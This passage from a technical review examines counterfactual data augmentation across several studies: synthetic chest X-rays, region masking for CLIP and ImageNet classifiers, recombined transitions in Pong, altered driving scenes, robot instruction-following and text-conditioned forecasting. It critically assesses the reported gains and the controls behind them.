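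When few labels are available, much of the benefit has little to do with the planted link. With 1% of the data labelled, newly sampled images raised the AUC by 0.089 at a bias level of 0.5, where there is no link, but by only 0.034 at 0.95. The larger gain is probably because the generator can also learn from unlabelled images.

At a bias level of 1, every man in the training data was healthy and every woman had an effusion. The AUC was 0.503 without synthetic images and 0.527 with causal edits, so both classifiers performed close to chance. The generator's training data included no men with effusions, so it could not separate the signs of disease from those of sex. The same lack of overlap limits augmentation of clinical notes.

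The causal diagram helps only if it is right. Ibrahim and colleagues reversed the diagram's arrows in an experiment on coloured digits, where they knew the true causal relations. For each edit they tested, the causal generator then did about as badly as the worse of the two simpler approaches.

### Hiding the regions behind a decision

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, alter images without a generator. They want to correct classifiers that recognise a swan by its head alone and fail when the head is out of sight, although the neck and wings would be enough for a person. During training, their method takes these steps:

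1. Pick a competing class that the model also considers likely, such as "coot" for a picture of a goose.
2. Find the regions whose removal moves the model most toward the competing class, adding one region at a time.
3. Keep the result only if hiding those regions reduces the lead of the correct class without changing the model's answer.
4. Fill the regions with a mixture of blur, coarse detail and average colour, and train on the new image with its original label.

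They tested this on three models. ImageNet-1k contains photographs in 1,000 classes, ImageNet-R contains cartoons, paintings and other renditions, and ImageNet-S contains sketches.

| Model | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 71.4% → 77.1% | 31.6% → 49.7% | 33.9% → 38.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.0% → 81.5% | 37.1% → 40.8% | 25.1% → 26.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 79.0% → 78.9% | 36.8% → 38.4% | 25.7% → 26.8% |

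The most prominent results are for CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. Chen and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its output. The classifier trained with masked images scored 5.70 percentage points higher on ImageNet-1k and 18.04 higher on ImageNet-R than the one trained without them.

This baseline seems weak. OpenAI reported about 76% on ImageNet-1k for a linear classifier on the same version of CLIP in 2021, which would reduce the first gain to about one point. CLIP can also classify pictures without training on ImageNet, by matching them to the names of the classes. Chen and colleagues do not report its accuracy when used this way, but it scored about 69% on ImageNet-R in other published tests. If the tests are comparable, training on photographs removed much of CLIP's ability to recognise cartoons and paintings, and the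 masked images restored only part of it. The other two models, which Chen and colleagues fine-tuned in full, gained 1.6 and 3.7 points on ImageNet-R.

Most of CLIP's gain also came from how the method fills the hidden regions rather than how it chooses them. The new way of choosing regions, without the mixed filling, raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by 3.1 points to 34.8%. The mixed filling added another 14.9 points. Chen and colleagues did not test the mixed filling on randomly chosen regions, so it is unclear how much the choice of region contributes to the full method.

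Masking uses the search method from counterfactual explanation, which looks for the smallest change that would alter a model's output. But it discards any image for which the output changes. The remaining altered copies keep their original labels. They differ from label-preserving counterfactuals as defined earlier, because masking a swan's head removes a genuine feature rather than a spurious one. The copies also do not show what a camera would have recorded under other conditions, except perhaps with something in front of the bird.

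Masking also has a different purpose. A view-flipped X-ray should teach a model to ignore the view, whereas a swan with a blurred head should teach it to use the neck and wings as well as the head. Masking might therefore counteract the narrowing Joshi and He found with edited text, where models learned to ignore genuine features that the editors had not changed.

### Built shifts and natural shifts

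Researchers created most of the shifts in the two X-ray studies from 2026 themselves. All of Xing and colleagues' debiasing results, and all but one of Ibrahim and colleagues' tests of classifier accuracy under bias, depend on a link created by selecting images. The researchers also knew which feature to edit, whereas a hospital would first have to find out which shortcut its model was using.

The exception is a test on X-rays from a hospital in Boston, with classifiers trained on the Stanford images. The training data still had the planted link between sex and disease, and 10% of the training images were labelled. The AUC was 0.873 without synthetic images, 0.892 with newly sampled images and 0.897 with edited ones. The causal generator made both kinds. This is modest evidence that synthetic images help at a new hospital, but the difference between the two kinds is too small to rank them.

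*RoentMod* tested training on edited images without a planted link. It trained a classifier on about 65,000 real NIH X-rays plus 136,000 synthetic ones, then tested it on images from Stanford and from a hospital in Spain. For five of six findings, the AUC was 1–11% higher than that of a ready-made classifier trained on NIH images, but the comparison lacked a size-matched control. The synthetic images were edits of other synthetic images, so they are not counterfactual cases in the strict sense.

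The generator behind *RoentMod* was trained on the Boston X-rays, but the comparison classifier was not. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a second hospital's data rather than from the edits. The same could be true of *CNS-Bench* (2025), which reports that fine-tuning a classifier on generated images with various shifts raised its accuracy on ImageNet-R by more than 10%. A generator trained on many cartoons and paintings can pass on some of that information to the classifier through its images.

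ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S are natural shifts in the sense that their pictures were not made to suit any of these methods. But a change from photographs to cartoons is larger and more obvious than most changes that occur in deployment. Chen and colleagues also tested CLIP on images with artificial noise, blur and changes in brightness, and masking raised its score on these by two to four points.

Artificial shifts can still be informative if they predict what happens under real ones. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) edited chest X-rays and mammograms to change attributes such as the scanner or the patient's recorded sex, then compared classifiers' accuracy on the edited images with their accuracy on real shifted ones. The edited images predicted the direction and relative size of the accuracy changes under real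 shifts substantially better than ordinary distortions did.

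## Experiments in forecasting, driving and robotics

In driving and robotics, researchers can sometimes obtain the true outcome of an altered case. A driving simulator can replay a scene with the traffic light changed, and a person can set up a robot's table again and demonstrate a different task. Forecasting studies are a useful contrast because forecasters usually can't obtain the true outcome. For example, they can't rerun a July week of 2015 without the rain.

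### Swapping movements between episodes

*Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) describes an early method that reuses recorded outcomes. The method is for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Each record is a *transition*, which consists of the state of every object, the agent's action and the state a moment later, which serves as the label.

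In billiards, most balls roll without touching most of the time. Where such a ball goes next depends only on its own position and speed, so it would have moved in the same way wherever the other balls were, as long as they stayed clear of it. The method, CoDA, works as follows:

1. Take two recorded transitions.
2. Work out which objects affect one another in each.
3. Pick an object, or a group of objects, that is independent of the rest in both.
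4. Copy its state, action and next state from the second transition into the first.
5. Check the new combination, and discard it if the copied object would now interact with another.

Suppose a red ball rolls from 20 to 25 cm along a line while a blue ball rolls from 80 to 78 cm. In another record, the blue ball rolls from 50 to 46 cm. Replacing the blue ball's movement in the first record with this one gives a new transition in which each ball moves as it did in one of the records. If the blue ball had instead rolled from 27 to 23 cm in the second record, the two balls would have collided in the new transition, and the last step would reject the combination.

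Recombining n records, each with m independent parts, gives up to nᵐ combinations, so 1,000 records of two balls could give a million. The grass records cannot be recombined this way because growth depends on the farm and the weather together, so no part of a record has its own outcome to copy into a new one.

CoDA still depends on the transfer assumption. Pitis and colleagues give the example of two rooms, one with an icy floor. A movement copied from the icy room would be wrong in the other, but data from either room alone would not show that the floor matters, because it never changes within a room. The method also requires information about which objects interact. In some experiments a neural network learned this, and in others the researchers treated objects more than 10 cm apart as independent. They warn that a poor model of the interactions can create invalid data.

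One experiment tested CoDA on a version of the video game Pong, with an agent that learned only from stored transitions. The table shows the agent's average success over ten runs.

| Real transitions | Real data only | One swapped case per real one | Three swapped cases per real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 13.2 | 43.8 | 40.9 |
| 50,000 | 22.8 | 66.6 | 64.4 |
| 100,000 | 63.0 | 77.8 | 82.7 |
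| 250,000 | 78.2 | 85.0 | 87.8 |

Training on 25,000 real transitions plus swapped cases worked as well as training on 75,000 real transitions alone, which gave a success of 43.2. Five swapped cases per real one did slightly worse than three at every dataset size. Swapping only produces moments when objects do not interact, so it makes collisions a smaller share of the training data, and playing Pong depends on hitting the ball.

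The agent played the same game that the data came from, so these results show that CoDA makes better use of limited data, but not that it prepares an agent for changed conditions. A successor, *MoCoDA* (2022), is meant to cover states and actions that the data do not contain. It chooses which combinations to cover, uses a learned model to predict what happens next, and trains the agent on the results, possibly for a new task. The model predicts each part of the scene only from the things that affect it, so according to *MoCoDA* it can be accurate for combinations it has never seen. This reasoning does not extend to values outside the data, such as a ball faster than any on record. Another drawback is that the outcomes are now a model's predictions, so its errors enter the training data.

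### An expert driver for altered scenes

Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024), in *Good Data Is All Imitation Learning Needs*, obtained the labels for altered driving scenes from an expert. Their expert is a rule-based program in the driving simulator CARLA that knows the exact position and speed of everything on the road. The driving model has to imitate it using only cameras and other sensors. Their method, CF-Driver, has four steps:

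1. The expert drives, and a boosted-tree model learns to predict its actions from the state of the four nearest road users or traffic lights.
2. DiCE alters that state slightly until the predicted action changes.
3. The simulator produces the sensor data for the altered scene, and the expert chooses an action in it.
4. The driving model trains on the original and altered scenes with the expert's actions as labels.

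In one scene, DiCE turned a green light red, and the expert's action changed from driving on to stopping. In another, it moved a motorcycle closer, with the same effect.

The tree model only proposes the alteration, and the label is the expert's action. This label is correct by definition because the aim is to imitate this expert. In other studies, a model in the same role made DiCE's labels circular.

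Samadi and colleagues started from InterFuser, an existing driving model, and trained it further with and without altered scenes. They trained on four simulated towns and tested on a fifth. The infraction score is 1 for a drive without violations, and the driving score combines it with the share of the route completed.

| Model | Ordinary cases | Altered cases | Route completed | Infraction score | Driving score |
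|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | none added | none added | 93.6% | 0.76 | 72.3 |
| With more ordinary scenes | 264,246 | 0 | 93.8% | 0.76 | 72.9 |
| With altered scenes (CF-Driver) | 234,736 | 32,711 | 96.2% | 0.88 | 84.2 |
| Expert | – | – | 99.1% | 0.87 | 86.9 |

The two added datasets differ in size by about 1%, so the second row is close to a size-matched control. Adding more ordinary scenes brought almost no improvement, while adding a dataset with 12% altered scenes closed four-fifths of the gap to the expert. Most of the gain came from committing fewer violations rather than completing more of the route.

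The size of the gain is less certain. Samadi and colleagues report only one score per model, without the variation between runs. InterFuser scores 68.3 in one of their tables and 72.3 in another, a difference of about a third of the gain.

The experiments also did not include scenes altered at random and labelled by the same expert. A simulator can place a pedestrian or a red light anywhere, and rare scenes of any kind might have helped as much as the ones selected using DiCE. The fifth town had new streets but the same simulated physics and traffic rules. On real roads, no program has the exact position of every object, and a human expert would have to judge what to do in a scene that never took place.

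### Rare behaviour in recorded traffic

*ECoSim* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) alters real traffic recordings from the self-driving company Waymo. It steers a chosen vehicle by training a small addition to a pretrained model that simulates how road users move, leaving the model itself unchanged. The steering signal can be a sketched path, a numerical summary of a driving pattern or a written instruction. With 1% of the available steering data, sketches reduced the average distance between simulated and recorded paths by 83% in the better of two traffic models.

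To create rare scenes, they find the 0.1% of recordings that a traffic model predicts worst, which contain behaviour such as aggressive U-turns, tight merges and threading between stopped cars. They then look for vehicles in similar surroundings in other recordings and make them behave the same way. CFA does something similar when it takes a template from the most similar paired record.

Giving the rare behaviour to vehicles in similar surroundings, rather than to randomly chosen vehicles, lowered the collision rate from 32% to 16% and the off-road rate from 16% to 7%. It also raised a driving-quality score out of 100 from 39 to 65.

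But 16% is still high compared with the collision rate of under 6% for unsteered vehicles in a separate test on ordinary scenes. Some rare manoeuvres are dangerous, but Chen and colleagues also describe steered vehicles that brake without accounting for the car behind or force their way into dense traffic because the steering signal overrides caution.

They report no test of whether a driving model improves after training on these scenes. They measure how closely vehicles follow the steering signal and how varied and safe the resulting traffic is. The scenes may still be useful for finding weaknesses in a driving system, which is one of their main purposes. Unlike in CF-Driver's scenes, the other road users' reactions are the traffic model's predictions, which is a weakness in training data. The rare behaviour comes from recordings that the model predicts poorly, so its predictions of how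 others would react to that behaviour may also be poor.

### One or two new demonstrations for a robot

Robots that follow written instructions can learn a spurious link between a scene and a task. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. If every demonstration at a table shows the robot picking up the middle cup, a model can predict the task from the sight of the table alone. On a standard simulated benchmark, the model OpenVLA-OFT completed 97% of tasks with instructions and 69% without any.

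Fang and colleagues then gave the models different but feasible instructions in the same simulated scenes. One of the strongest models, π0.5, completed 13% of the new tasks and carried out the old task 61% of the time. Removing the object used in the old task raised the average success of three models on one set of new tasks from 20% to 40%, so the presence of the familiar object had caused some of their failures to follow the new instructions.

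In an experiment on a real robot arm, π0.5 was trained with 20 demonstrations of the main task in each scene and zero, one or two of each neglected task. The main task was to pick up the middle of three cups in one scene and to stack cups in the other. The table shows the number of successes in 10 trials for each neglected instruction.

| Neglected instruction | No demonstrations | One | Two | None, with guidance | One, with guidance | Two, with guidance |
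|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the left cup | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Pick up the right cup | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Put the cup on the plate | 3 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Put the cup in the basket | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Total out of 40 | 3 | 8 | 22 | 8 | 20 | 30 |

Without guidance, two demonstrations of each neglected task raised the total number of successes from 3 to 22. The individual counts are noisy, since two successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%. The small declines in the table are therefore weak evidence that performance fell. With so few demonstrations, the result may also depend on which ones the researchers recorded.

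Guidance is Fang and colleagues' method for increasing the instruction's effect on the robot's movement. It works like guidance in image generators. A strength of 1.5 makes the effect one and a half times as large. One demonstration with guidance worked nearly as well as two without it, but with no demonstrations, three of the four tasks stayed at zero even with guidance. The researchers acknowledge that guidance cannot create a skill the model lacks.

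A person operated the arm for each added demonstration, so none is an altered copy. But each shows what a label-changing counterfactual is meant to show, a nearly identical scene with a different instruction and the right movement for it. The added demonstrations also took little effort to collect, since there were only two for each of the two neglected tasks, compared with 20 for the main one. Fang and colleagues did not test adding the same number of extra demonstrations of the main task, which would have strengthened the spurious link.

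### Forecasts for conditions stated in text

*What if Tomorrow is the World Cup Final?* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TADiff, a model that forecasts a series such as traffic volume from its history and a text about the future. Each real history has only one real future, so the training data contain few combinations of history and text. Gu and colleagues add more by pairing histories with texts from other records, though these new pairs have no recorded outcomes. To avoid severe conflicts between text and history, they draw several texts at random and keep the one most similar to the history's own description.

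In place of an outcome, they use a separate scoring model, which they train on real records. It learns to give high scores to a history and its own continuation, and to a series and its own description, and lower scores to mismatched pairs. A forecast for an invented condition then gets two scores:

- *consistency with the history*: how well the forecast preserves features that should not change
- *consistency with the text*: how well the forecast fits the stated condition

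Fine-tuning changes the forecasting model to increase a weighted sum of the two scores. The same scores then serve as the test for invented conditions.

Gu and colleagues tested the scoring model by having it pick the right match from three candidates, where guessing would be right 33% of the time. On traffic data from Istanbul, it picked the right history for 92% of the series and the right text for 98%. On data from electricity transformers, it picked the right history for only 55%. The candidates were real histories and texts, so the test does not show whether the scoring model can detect a wrong forecast for an event that never happened.

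On the traffic data, fine-tuning raised consistency with the history from 17.3 to 18.1 and consistency with the text from 78.1 to 78.6 for invented conditions. These gains are expected, since the two scores were also the training target. On real traffic outcomes, however, the mean absolute error rose from 0.31 to 0.35, or about 13%. On the transformer data, it barely changed, from 0.58 to 0.57. Gu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning preserves accuracy, but the traffic result is evidence against this.

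Despite what the title suggests, the texts for three of the four real datasets, including traffic, describe the shape of the future series rather than the event that causes it, such as a World Cup final. A program measured properties of each series, such as its trend and number of peaks, and put them into sentences. To forecast traffic on the day of a final, a user would therefore already have to know roughly how the final affects traffic. When the model is tested on real outcomes, the texts also give it information about the real future, so its errors are not comparable with those of a forecaster who has only the past.

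Gu and colleagues had true outcomes for an artificial dataset, because they generated each series from a formula and could change the conditions. TADiff's error on this dataset was 0.54, compared with 0.55 for the next best model. They did not fine-tune on it because it already contained outcomes for varied conditions. They could have hidden some of those outcomes, fine-tuned on the scores alone and measured whether the forecasts came closer to the hidden values.

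### Observed and inferred outcomes

The most direct comparison between the two kinds of outcome comes from Pitis and colleagues' Pong experiment. As an alternative to swapping, they had a group of seven neural networks predict the next state. They added one predicted case for each real one, the same number as with swapping.

| Real transitions | Real data only | With predicted outcomes | With swapped outcomes |
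|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 13.2 | 18.5 | 43.8 |
| 75,000 | 43.2 | 46.0 | 73.4 |
| 150,000 | 77.4 | 72.6 | 82.2 |

Predicted outcomes helped much less than swapped ones, and with 150,000 real transitions they seem to have done harm. Pitis and colleagues also tested a game in which shapes move around a screen. The added cases helped the agent when a neural network only determined which objects were interacting, but the agent did poorly when the same network also predicted where the objects would go. Learning that two objects do not affect each other seems to be easier than predicting exactly how each will move.

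Comparisons between studies support the same conclusion, but more weakly, because the tasks and measures differ. The driving and robot studies reported large gains with labels from an expert or a person, whereas fine-tuning on a learned score made the traffic forecasts worse. The expert's actions and the new demonstrations also added new information, which a CFA case does not. Some of the gain therefore comes from collecting extra labels where they are useful, rather than from altering old records.

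Inferred outcomes can still work when a simple rule describes the change. In the electricity study, Kjærnli and colleagues picked a random point between the fourth and sixth day of each week-long series and raised all values after it, including the 24 hours that the model had to forecast. The labels are therefore correct only if a jump in electricity use lasts. This assumption was close enough to the real test series that training on the altered copies reduced the median error. The largest remaining errors came from series that were almost flat at zero before the jump. Better labels would not have helped there, because none of the altered copies had that shape.

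Grass researchers could observe some of the missing outcomes too. They could put rain shelters over some plots on a sandy farm and a clay farm, leave neighbouring plots open and measure the growth on each. The difference would show how much a drought as long as the trial reduces growth on each soil. The labelling rules for CFA have to rely on assumptions about this effect.
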